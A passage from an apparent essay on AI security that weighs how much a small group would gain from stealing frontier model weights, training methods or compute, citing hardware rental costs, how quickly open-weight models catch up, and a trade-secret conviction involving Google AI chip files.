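The thieves would still need hardware to run a stolen model. Frontier developers don't disclose how large their models are, but one with 2.4 trillion parameters, like the largest Qwen3.8, takes up 2.4 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Just holding it in memory requires 30 H100s, which cost about $720,000 a year to rent. Ten people with an investor could afford that, and no terms of use would stop them from using the model to build a competitor.

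The group's advantage wouldn't last, because open-weight models have recently been matching the best closed ones after roughly four to ten months. A stolen model would therefore save the group less than a year of waiting, unless it was an unreleased model well ahead of anything on the market. A few months might be decisive in a race to self-improving AI, but they are hardly worth the risk for a group that only wants to build advanced AI eventually.

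A stolen method could be useful for longer than stolen compute. If it triples algorithmic efficiency, every later training run gets three times as much out of the same chips, and the victim can't take the knowledge back as Amazon took back its servers. But much of what frontier developers know concerns very large systems. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files while setting up his own AI company in China. Many of them described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. That information would be of little use to ten people with eight chips. And if a stolen training method helps only above 10^25 FLOP, the group would still need $13 million to rent the chips for a single run.
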